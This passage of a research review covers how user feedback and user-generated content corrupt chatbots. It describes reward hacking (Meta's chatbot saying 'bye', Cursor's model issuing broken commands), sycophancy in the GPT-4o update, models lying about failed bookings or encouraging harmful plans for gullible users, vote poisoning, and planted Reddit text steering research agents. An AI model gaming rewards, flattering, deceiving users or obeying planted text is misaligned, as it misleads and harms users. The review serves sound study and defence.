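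Nadaf then blocked this pattern while fine-tuning the model on bad examples. The share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. Adding the pattern to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. The bad examples seem to have taught the model to write like someone who is reckless about most things. But blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it is not yet a practical defence.

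This suggests how users could teach a chatbot more than phrases to repeat. If a group of users keeps supplying or rewarding reckless medical advice, a chatbot trained on those conversations might also become reckless about money or violence, even if no user mentioned either subject. An investigator therefore could not rule out users as the cause of an offensive reply just because no user message resembled it. Nadaf also found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects produced more general misalignment than the sum of the separate effects. Hostile users who talk about many subjects might therefore do more damage than the same number who stick to one.

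But the bad examples in these experiments were not mixed with a much larger volume of ordinary conversation, as a few hostile users' messages would be. The effect also varies between models. Betley and colleagues found that it largely disappeared when they presented the insecure code as material for a security course, which suggested that the apparent intent mattered. In Nadaf's model, however, the educational version led to at least as many misaligned answers as the ordinary insecure code (4.5–8.0%, against 1.8–5.2%). *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) warns that the effects of training settings such as the learning rate, and of forgetting earlier safety training, can be mistaken for effects of the data. Larger models can also be affected. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter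 Llama on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%.

### Optimus: a defence for fine-tuning on abusive conversations

A developer who fine-tunes a chatbot on public conversations usually doesn't know how many are abusive. Cheruvu and colleagues designed Optimus for this situation. It works in three steps:

1. A safety classifier marks conversations that look toxic. The researchers' own version asks an existing chatbot, LLaMA-2-Chat, whether it would be safe to continue the conversation.
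2. Optimus replaces each marked reply with a harmless one, either a stock phrase or a sympathetic answer that another model writes to fit the conversation. The developer fine-tunes the chatbot on the corrected data.
3. Preference training then uses each original reply and its replacement as a pair, making the replacement more likely and the original less.

In the main test, Cheruvu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-Chat 7B on two datasets. In the first, 30% of the examples were openly offensive. In the second, 10% contained subtler faults, such as agreeing with an abusive remark or ignoring signs that a user was in distress. These are the percentages of toxic replies to toxic messages, with the researchers' classifier and sympathetic replacements:

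| Fine-tuning data and defence | Openly offensive | Subtler faults |
|---|---|---|
| No toxic examples | 8.8 | 13.1 |
| Toxic examples, no defence | 50.8 | 59.6 |
| Marked examples removed | 28.2 | 44.1 |
| Marked replies replaced | 7.1 | 7.6 |
| Replacement and preference training | 1.2 | 3.2 |

Removing the marked examples helped but left much of the problem. If a classifier misses one in ten of 12,000 toxic examples, 1,200 remain in the data. Removal also doesn't teach the model how to answer an abusive message, whereas replacing the toxic replies gives it better ones to copy. Preference training also teaches the model to avoid the toxic replies the classifier found, and the model can generalise from these to some that the classifier missed. Like the results of Li and colleagues, this suggests that toxic text can be more useful when the training identifies it as toxic than when the developer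 removes it.

Optimus works less well with a poor classifier. With OpenAI's moderation tool and sympathetic replacements, 15.4% of replies in the openly offensive test were still toxic, compared with 8.8% for clean data. Cheruvu and colleagues say that Optimus can tolerate a classifier that misses 85% of one type of toxicity. This held for biased opinions and ignoring distress, where the rate of toxic replies stayed near or below that for clean data, but the rate was 46% when the classifier missed 85% of the examples of agreeing with abuse. Agreeing with abuse, the yea-sayer's fault, is probably one of the most important failures for a chatbot among hostile users.

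The measured rates are also probably too low, because the classifier was conservative in labelling replies toxic and detected only about 60% of the toxic ones. This affects the absolute figures more than it affects comparisons.

The defence roughly doubled the fine-tuning time, from 1.22 to 2.49 hours on two A100 processors, not counting the time spent writing the replacement replies. The chatbot also became somewhat worse at predicting what people said in harmless conversations, although its replies stayed about as coherent. Optimus is not designed to remove toxicity that the original model already had.

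Cheruvu and colleagues also tested a smaller chatbot that retrained periodically on its recent conversations, including some with simulated attackers who tried to get past its filters. Without a defence, 54.8% of its replies to toxic messages were toxic. An earlier system of filters cut this to 18.1%, and Optimus cut it to 0.6%. Optimus evaluates only the messages, but a developer could also discount everything a hostile user contributes.

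### Applying these results to a live platform

The researchers chose the test messages, so the percentages from these experiments don't measure how often users would get toxic replies. In the main Optimus tests, chatbots fine-tuned on toxic examples gave almost no toxic replies to harmless messages. If 5% to 30% of real messages are abusive, the range Dinan and colleagues cite, the undefended LLaMA chatbot's 50.8% toxic reply rate would become about 2.5% to 15% of all replies. Polite users would get more toxic replies from the smaller chatbot that retrained on its recent conversations. After the simulated attacks, and without a defence, 13.8% of its replies to harmless messages were toxic.

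Fixed datasets also leave out how people respond to a chatbot. If it starts giving shocking answers, some users will leave and others will come for more, which changes the next batch of training conversations. The simulated attackers in the Optimus test followed strategies the researchers set, and could not attract other users. Outsiders also don't know how much social-media text companies use. Xing and colleagues calculate that social and user-generated sources make up about 17% of The Pile, a well-known public collection, but they caution that this figure is not an estimate for commercial models.

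None of these experiments can show that training text caused a particular failure such as Tay's or Grok's. To show this, the company would have to retrain its model from scratch without the suspect posts and give both versions the same messages. Retraining a large model costs far more than deleting a few instructions, which is what xAI did with Grok.

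## When users' votes train the model

Training a chatbot on users' votes can make it behave badly without anyone intending harm. If users vote for responses that agree with them, a model trained on those votes may agree with them more, even when they are mistaken.

### How a vote changes a model

A developer can train directly on the votes. One method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), makes answers with a thumbs-up more likely and answers with a thumbs-down less likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to its earlier version. But most people never vote, so a developer may instead use the votes to train a reward model, which can also score answers that nobody has rated.

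Meta has described how it did this with a real product. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on the heart emojis that people gave to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one reply in a thousand received a heart. The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with the same weights on helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts, and randomly assigned real users to one of the three:

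| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Because the assignment was random, differences between users can't explain the extra hearts. The replies became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The model also learned to say goodbye. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to someone who was still typing. Per million replies, it received about 280 more hearts than the baseline and said "bye" in about 21,000 more replies. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises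 its score without doing what the developer wanted.

Users also rarely give hearts to refusals, so the reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. Removing such examples from its training data barely helped. Han and colleagues relied instead on a separate safety reward, but the safety score still fell somewhat in both versions trained on hearts.

### How a liking for agreement becomes flattery

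Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human preferences makes a model more sycophantic. They consider a user who believes something false, and divide the model's possible answers into those that go along with the belief and those that correct it. In an idealised version of the training, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

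old probability × e^(βr)

where r is the reward model's score for the answer and β is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Agreement becomes more common if e^(βr) is larger on average for the agreeing answers than for the corrections.

Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and answers that agree score one point higher than corrections. Training with β = 1 raises the rate of agreement to about 40%, and β = 2 raises it to about 65%. The voters' preferences are the same in both cases, and the difference comes from the developer's choice of a higher β. A model that never agreed with the belief before training would not start to, because training multiplies the existing probability, which is zero. A model that rarely agrees with false beliefs before training is therefore harder to turn into one that flatters users.

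Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement higher than correction, using questions on which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. Human preferences therefore favoured the truth over flattery on most of these questions.

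Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as with a thumbs-up button, because someone who holds a misconception may mistake agreement for accuracy. They did not test this. They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. Using this penalty requires reliably detecting when an answer endorses a false belief, which is difficult when the user only hints at the belief.

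### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out its update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its account of 2 May, quoted in the first section, the company also explained how the update got through its checks.

Besides adding the reward signal based on users' votes, the update changed how the model used memory and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. Meta's experiment shows how adding one reward can weaken the effect of another. The weight on helpfulness was the same in all three versions, but the helpfulness score fell as the weight on hearts rose, because the model was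 also being trained to get hearts.

The update generally did well on OpenAI's prepared tests. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial was unlikely to reveal sycophancy, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same signal it had just trained the model to improve.

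Some expert testers who talked to the model before release said it felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly reported. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions, even though the measurements were favourable. It released the update, citing positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

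By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative and user trials looked good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before release, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model first, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations, but it did not promise to stop training on votes.

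Users' votes probably contributed to the GPT-4o failure, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and the votes were only one of the changes it suspected. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. To measure the effect of the votes, the company would have to train the same update without them and compare the two versions, and its account describes no such test. Han and colleagues did change only the weight on the users' signal, but they studied hearts and cheerfulness, not agreement with false beliefs.

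### Models that single out susceptible users

A model can also learn to misbehave only with the people who reward it for doing so. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed this with simulated users. Llama 3 8B, which had already had safety training, held conversations with another language model that played the user and rated the replies. The researchers trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations using KTO, then repeated the cycle with the new version. They used four settings:

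| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success, or talk users out of booking |
| Advice on a risky act | Replies that followed a good experience of the act | To leave out the drawbacks |
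| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The researchers first assumed that every user would reward it. They then divided the therapy users into two groups, one gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the other independent-minded, and only the first group rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when the first group made up 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving the other 98% suitable advice.

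This happens because the chatbot can satisfy both groups at once. Any clue in a conversation that predicts how the user will vote can come to control the answer. The result resembles the backdoors in the previous section, but the trigger is a personality trait and nobody planted it. The chatbot didn't need to be told explicitly that a user was gullible, since other differences between the groups worked too.

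Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the chatbot behaved almost as badly in the therapy setting as it had without them. It scored better on standard safety tests, however, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the remedy had worked.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. They tried four versions of this filter, one of which used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. The filters often helped, but none was best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter was less likely to detect. Filtering removes only the harmful conversations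 it detects, so training can still reward subtler ways of getting the same vote.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often failed to distinguish the harmful models from the original, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not differ at all. The model's written reasoning was also unreliable as a check, because it nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. Training on similar feedback also made Gemma 2 models behave worse, including one with 27 billion parameters, so the problem was not limited to Llama.

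The study's main weakness is that the researchers decided how the simulated users would vote. They concede that the advice setting was unrealistic, because users who went ahead with the risky act always had a good experience and rated later replies accordingly. The experiments show what training can do if some users reward harmful answers, but they don't measure how many real users would do so.

### What real votes show

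Later evidence from users' ratings of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, supports the assumption that some users reward harmful answers. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 interactions rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They used an automatic classifier to identify conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, make value judgements for the user, or take over personal decisions and actions. All three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up votes than the average conversation.

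Users voted less favourably in some of the cases where harm seemed to have actually occurred. People who had sent a message drafted by the chatbot and then regretted it gave far fewer thumbs-up votes than average. But people who had apparently adopted false beliefs still voted more favourably than average. Developers can learn from votes about harm that users have noticed, but training on those votes can also reward the chatbot for harm that users have missed.

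Each vote covered a whole conversation and users saw no alternative, so these figures don't show that they preferred the harmful answers to better ones. Serious cases were also rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs.

Another result suggests that a reward model need not reproduce users' bias. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful answers, generated 32 answers to each, and selected among them with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. This neither increased nor reduced the share of harmful answers by much, so a developer who uses broader criteria than votes may avoid making the problem worse. However, choosing among existing answers is a weaker test than many rounds of training, in which a model can learn new ways to win votes.

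The finding that a chatbot can learn to pick out susceptible people still rests on simulations. Williams and colleagues say that testing this on real users would be expensive and might raise ethical problems. Meta's trial used real people, but its published results are averages over all users or over types of conversation, which could easily hide a change affecting 2% of users.

### False claims from one account

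Hillel and colleagues examined what one dishonest voter could achieve with ordinary access, which means writing prompts and voting on the answers, but not editing the training data or writing the model's replies. The model has to produce a false claim itself before the attacker can upvote it, and the researchers found prompts that made it do so often enough.

Their main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, a model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it with KTO on 2,000 examples of feedback. The attacker supplied 200 of these (10%), and the rest represented ordinary users. The researchers then tested the model without the attacker's prompts:

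| What the attacker promoted | False or unsafe choice, two options | False or unsafe answer, open question |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about invented animals | 51–65% (5% before) | Almost no effect |
| False financial news | 80.7% (34% before) | Almost no effect |
| Insecure program code | 53% | 60% |

For comparison, an attacker who could insert false answers about the invented animals directly into the training data got the model to choose them 97% of the time and to repeat them in 93% of open answers. With ordinary access, the model mostly returned to its original answer on open questions. In a preliminary test with 5,000 attacker examples out of 10,000, it repeated the false claims in only 16% of open answers. The difference between the two kinds of access is therefore much larger for open questions, which are what people usually ask a chatbot.

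Insecure code was easier to induce, perhaps because the model could already write it and training only had to make it more likely. On this evidence, one account's votes can increase a model's existing harmful behaviour more easily than they can change its factual claims.

As in the experiments with poisoned documents, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Scores on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer would not have detected the problem from that test.

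It is uncertain how far these results apply to commercial chatbots. Zephyr chose the false news a third of the time before the attack, and a larger model may know the facts better. The researchers ran their prompts on GPT-5, which produced the false content 43% of the time, but they did not train it on the votes. They repeated some tests with Qwen2.5-7B, a model about the same size as Zephyr. The shift was much smaller with direct preference optimisation than with KTO, at 11% on the two-option questions and 5% in open answers. Companies may also discard suspicious votes, and an attacker would need the company to use hundreds of votes from a single account.

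### Learning from what users say next

Votes are scarce as well as easy to misread. According to *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), only 1–3% of users are willing to give explicit feedback. Many more respond in the conversation, by correcting the chatbot or asking it to try again. Of about 89,000 real conversations, 12% contained signs of dissatisfaction and 5% signs of satisfaction. DRIFT trains the model on pairs of answers, treating an answer that drew a complaint as the worse one and a new answer from the current model as the better one. Two rounds of this training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 48.7 to 51.7 on a test built from real users' requests.

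Companies have begun to use such signals in live products. Cursor's *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) describes how the company retrains the model behind its coding assistant on user interactions, in cycles of about five hours. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and users kept slightly more of the assistant's edits. But according to a summary on daily.dev, the model also learned to cheat, by issuing broken commands to avoid negative rewards and by putting off edits with unnecessary questions. As with the goodbyes from Meta's chatbot, no user had tried to teach it these shortcuts.

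The method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* calculates how likely the model is to write each word of its answer, with and without the user's next message in the context, and trains on the difference. It does not need to decide whether the user was satisfied. If the user replies by asking for a more formal email, for example, the method penalises words such as "Hey".

Training Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations selected for containing feedback raised its score on a general helpfulness test from 49.3 to 51.9. Training it on the same number of randomly chosen conversations raised that score to 50.7, but lowered its score on hard mathematics and coding questions from 14.0 to 13.4. Irrelevant messages seem to do little damage. If a user asks for an email and then for the answer to a multiplication, the second request hardly changes the probabilities of the words in the email,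 so the model learns almost nothing from it.

However, a hostile message can be relevant. If a user insists that a correct answer is wrong, and the model would give in after reading the complaint, this method could train it to abandon the correct answer before anyone complains. The model also adapts quickly. In a simulation with one user who preferred short, casual answers, after 50 interactions judges preferred the trained model to the original more than 85% of the time. When the simulated user's preferences reversed, the model soon followed, so a hostile user could also change its behaviour quickly. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026) raises a similar concern about chatbots that update themselves during a conversation, because users can steer the updates through their messages, which serve as training data.

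Kleine Buening and colleagues, who developed the method, warn that users' replies may reward evasive, misleading or rule-breaking answers, and that someone could exploit continual personalisation to make a model unsafe over time. They write that their method "does not by itself distinguish between benign and adversarial learning signals". They suggest giving the model principles for interpreting users' messages, but did not test whether this would work.

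## Chatbots that read users' posts while answering

Users' posts can change a chatbot's answers without being used to train it, if the chatbot looks them up while composing a reply. In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, answers that a language model writes from search results, to everyone in the United States. People who asked how to keep cheese on a pizza soon got advice to add "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" to the sauce. The advice came from a joke posted on Reddit 11 years earlier, according to 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith*. The $60 million is what Google was paying Reddit each year for its content.

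### How a joke became advice

The system turns the user's question into one or more searches, and a search engine ranks the matching pages. Software copies text from some of those pages into the model's context, and the model writes an answer based on it. Reading a post this way does not change the model's parameters, so deleting the post can end its effect once the search engine updates its records.

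Google explained the mistake in a blog post, Google's *AI Overviews*. The company had designed the feature to show only information that top search results supported. Errors usually occurred because the system had misread the question or the language of a page, or had found little good information on the subject. Google wrote that forums often contain authentic first-hand experience but had sometimes led to unhelpful advice, such as the advice about glue. A similar answer recommended eating rocks. Almost nobody had written seriously about how many rocks to eat, so the system relied on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished.

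Most people reading the thread would have recognised the Reddit user's post as a joke, and the user was not trying to mislead a chatbot. The bad advice required both the post and a system that treated it as a serious suggestion. Google chose to use Reddit posts as evidence, though it could not control what people had written there 11 years earlier.

Google said it had made more than a dozen technical improvements, including limiting satire, showing fewer overviews for nonsensical questions, and restricting user-generated content "in responses that could offer misleading advice". It did not explain how the system identifies such responses. It also reported finding content policy violations in fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries with an overview. Those policies concern harmful or obscene content, which an answer can avoid and still be false, so this figure doesn't measure how often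 the overviews were wrong.

The glue advice came back within weeks. Fortune's *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) describes a report by The Verge that Google was again telling people how much glue to use, now citing a Business Insider article about the original mistake. When Fortune's reporters tried similar searches, no overview appeared. Deleting the Reddit joke would not have prevented the second answer, because news articles had repeated the joke. Grok's surname spread in much the same way, through pages discussing an earlier failure.

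Google has since given users' posts more prominence. In *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, Budaraju (2026) announced that Google's AI answers would include previews of online discussions and social media, with details such as the name of the author or community. Engadget's *Google's AI search results will now turn to Reddit for expert advice* points out that the company's sample screenshot showed quotations from Reddit and other forums under the heading "Expert Advice". Naming the community helps readers judge a post, but calling it expert advice could make them trust it too much.

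### Research agents that keep finding the same pages

A deep-research agent runs many searches on a question and writes a report with citations. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that these searches often return the same few pages, which anyone can add to. A single page can therefore affect the report even when the agent runs many searches.

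The researchers put 176 questions in 11 topic groups to three openly available agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The topics included cancelling an internet contract, choosing antivirus software and finding a Mexican restaurant in Austin. They chose subjects on which people value other users' advice and somebody could profit from manipulating that advice, so the results do not represent searches in general.

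User-generated pages made up 17–23% of the pages the agents retrieved, and more than half of these user-generated pages came from Reddit. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-generated page that the agent retrieved for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 wordings of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners. A misleading comment on a page like that could affect many people, even if they word their questions differently.

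The researchers also examined two commercial products, but could see only the pages cited in the final reports. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% (3 of 748) of those from OpenAI Deep Research. OpenAI's product may have read more such pages without citing them. Still, both products answered the same questions and could search the same public web, so the gap suggests that the choice of sources depends heavily on the developer.

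### How often an altered page affected a report

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of planted text by intercepting the open agents' search results. When a search returned a chosen page, their software added about 13 words recommending an invented product or business before the agent read the result. They did not change the real website. In one example, they added praise for a fictitious restaurant, Sol Azteca, to a Reddit result. The agent Co-STORM then called the restaurant "highly recommended" and cited the Reddit page.

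A report could mention the invented name only if the search returned the altered page and the agent then used the added text. Zhang and colleagues express this as

Pr[M] = Pr[E] × Pr[M | E]

where E means that the agent received the altered page and M means that the report mentioned the invented name. Pr[M | E] is a conditional probability, the chance of a mention among only those cases in which the agent received the page. The full formula would also include mentions that occurred without the page, but there were none.

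Suppose someone has praised an invented insurer on a forum, and 200 people ask an agent for a report on travel insurance. The search returns the forum page for 80 of them (40%), and the agent mentions the insurer in 30 of those 80 reports (37.5%), so the insurer appears in 15% of all reports (0.40 × 0.375 = 0.15). The number of affected reports would fall to 15 if the search engine returned the page half as often, or if the agent were half as likely to use the text. Reducing either probability to zero would prevent every mention, so the forum and the agent interact, like the model and the platform in the first section.

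These are the published results when the researchers altered one page per topic for each agent:

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent received the altered page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Mentions, among reports where it received the page | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| Mentions, among all reports | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |

The paper's abstract gives 38–51% as the share of reports that cited the planted text. In the detailed results, this range is the share that mentioned the invented name, counting only reports for which the search returned the altered page. Among all reports, 22–37% mentioned the name and 34–61% cited the page. Citations were more common because an agent can cite a page without repeating everything on it.

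The abstract's figure of 30–53% for a larger attack on "an entire subreddit" (one of Reddit's communities) has the same problem. In the detailed results, this range is the rate of mentions after the researchers altered three full discussion threads per topic, again counting only reports for which the agent received an altered thread. Across all reports, the rate was 18–31%. The planted text made up at most 4% of what the agents retrieved, so the genuine comments around it reduced its influence less than one might expect.

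The agents' design seems to have affected how they handled the added text. All three used the same search service and language model (GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024). Co-STORM added every search snippet it received to its working notes. OmniThink kept only the passages most similar to the section it was writing, and it mentioned the invented names least often. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the researchers altered whichever page each agent retrieved most often, which could differ between agents.

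The results also varied by subject. When the agents received the altered page, they mentioned an invented roadside-assistance company in 45–100% of reports but an invented cryptocurrency in 0–30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model was more likely to treat an unknown currency as dubious. These differences are rough because each topic had only 11 to 33 questions.

### Invented supplements

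Some companies already try to influence chatbots in this way. In June 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that the moderators said companies were using the community to influence AI search. Their statement does not show that any chatbot changed its answers.

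Zhang and colleagues then simulated such an attempt with 460 questions based on Reddit posts about supplements. They chose substances with little or no authoritative evidence of benefit and added text about a nonexistent compound. Co-STORM received the altered text for 99 questions (21.5%) and mentioned the compound in 46 reports (10%). When it received the text, it mentioned the compound 46.5% of the time, close to the 50.6% in the main experiment. The lower overall rate therefore came mostly from searches returning the altered page less often. The researchers counted appearances of the compound's name, which could include passing remarks that some users had switched to it as well as direct recommendations.

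In the main experiment, by contrast, Co-STORM never received the altered page for general questions about supplements for weight loss or building muscle. For weight loss, the researchers think this was because health authorities and similar sources filled the results. Users' posts probably have more influence on obscure subjects with fewer reliable pages, as with Google's answer about eating rocks.

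Zhang and colleagues did not attack the commercial systems because they would have had to publish false recommendations on the real web, which they considered unethical. Gemini's citations show that it relies on pages that outsiders can edit, but not how often it would repeat a planted claim. A newer model might be less likely to repeat one than GPT-4o-mini. The experiments also left out moderators, who might remove planted text before a search engine found it.

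### Excluding sources and detecting planted text

An operator can prevent the effect by ignoring sites where the public can post. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight such sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and ran all 176 questions through Co-STORM again. Blocking the sites stops text planted there from reaching the agent, but it also removes people's posts about their genuine experiences. The agent did not search for replacement pages, so it used an average of 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5.

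Zhang and colleagues conclude that blocking makes reports worse, but the loss they measured was small. A model graded the reports from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.30 before blocking and 4.26 after. The variety of sources also fell slightly. They argue that these measures mostly reflect how well the model writes and may miss the value of first-hand accounts. That is plausible, since someone trying to cancel a contract may learn more from other customers than from the company's website. Readers' ratings of both versions would show whether the loss matters to them. Blocking also fails if someone plants text on a site that isn't blocked.

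Simple detectors did not reliably find the planted text. Some detectors measure how predictable a passage is to a language model, on the theory that manipulated text will be less predictable. The researchers tried three of these on 300 altered and 300 ordinary snippets. The detectors scored between 0.62 and 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The planted text was also more predictable than genuine posts, so a filter that removed the less predictable text would mostly have removed genuine posts.

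A language model could instead judge each snippet before the agent reads it. Zhang and colleagues calculated that this would increase the number of model calls by 7–11% if only user-generated pages were checked, and by 33–61% if every page were checked. They did not report how well such a check would work, but checking only user-generated pages would add few enough calls that it may be worth testing.

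Checking the finished report was no more successful. The researchers compared each affected report with the one the agent wrote for the same question when no text had been planted. The two were more alike than unaffected reports on different questions within the same topic. This is an easy standard to meet, because different questions produce different reports, but one added recommendation would probably be hard to spot anyway. An operator also has no unaffected version to compare with.

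In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Tingwei Zhang said that moderators can't forbid people to recommend restaurants just because a chatbot might repeat the recommendation. He said that language models treat a random Reddit comment almost the same as an article on a government website, and that the problem was more for AI companies to solve. His co-author Hal Triedman said that the agents rely on the judgement of volunteer moderators and editors, who are under growing strain from people trying to manipulate them. Reddit replied that it has detected inauthentic accounts for 20 years and will ask suspicious automated accounts to verify that a human is behind them. The article also reports that a German court has ruled that Google can be liable for the content of its AI Overviews.

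### Notes from earlier conversations

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can add stored notes about the user to the context of a new conversation. These notes can make answers more useful, but can also make the chatbot more likely to agree with the user's mistaken beliefs.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models invented notes about a user, together with 200 neutral questions whose answers should not have depended on the notes. A model failed a question if at least one of its three answers deferred to the user's beliefs or self-image. The median failure rate was 97.8%. This does not estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, because the researchers had searched for combinations of notes and questions that made models fail. Removing the notes substantially reduced failures, so the notes were a cause, although the models were somewhat sycophantic without them.

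The failure rate also depended on the model. GPT-5.2 failed on 59% of the samples, while Grok 4, Gemini 3 Pro and one version of Qwen3 failed on all of them. Every model received the same notes and questions, so differences between users can't explain this gap.

Removing notes has a drawback, as blocking websites does. When Pulipaka and colleagues gave the models only notes that closely matched the question, the average rate of sycophantic failures fell from 88% to 14%. But the models then failed to use helpful notes in 97% of the cases that required them, up from 20%. Having another model select the notes barely reduced sycophancy. Instructing the models to judge each note's relevance and never treat the user's opinions as fact balanced these two kinds of failure better.

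The way software writes the notes can also add to the problem. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared three memory systems with models that read the earlier conversations directly. The memory systems produced more sycophancy, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts notes from a conversation. Including the chatbot's side of the conversation reduced the sycophancy. One possible reason is that a note may record what the user believed but leave out the chatbot's correction.

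When several people use an agent with a shared memory, one person's harmless remark can cause the agent to mislead another. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital employee who asks for the number of patients "last year" and explains that this means the past 12 months. The agent stores the explanation. When a colleague asks the same question but means the calendar year, the agent applies the stored meaning and gives the wrong number without any warning.

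The researchers tested this with two agents running on GPT-4o, one for searching hospital records and another for a shared Slack workspace. They chose tasks that the agents could do correctly, then repeated them after adding another user's interaction to the shared memory. The added interaction changed the result in 57–71% of runs. The researchers designed the interactions to conflict with the later tasks, so such errors would be rarer in an ordinary office. But the agents did the same tasks correctly without the stored interaction, which shows that the errors came from reusing it, even though nobody had said anything false or hostile.

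Yang and colleagues also had a model remove personal preferences and local definitions before the agent stored an interaction. This cut the rate from 57% to 6% in the Slack test, but only from 71% to 33% with one of the two hospital databases. The hospital agent's memory contained program code as well as text, and cleaning the text did not reliably remove a user's assumptions from the code.

### Forums where AI agents write the posts

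On some platforms, AI agents write the posts that other agents read. Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days its agents seemed to have founded a religion and published manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. If the agents had provoked one another into this, it would show that chatbots can develop hostile behaviour together without hostile people.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that people had probably started most of the behaviour seen on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents. Most of the agents ran on software that woke them at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more, so irregular posting suggested that a person was telling the agent when to post. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly and 54.8% irregularly, with the rest in between. Li also traced six widely publicised episodes to their first posts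 and found that none had clearly begun with an agent acting on its own. The forum's suggestions to agents had prompted one of them.

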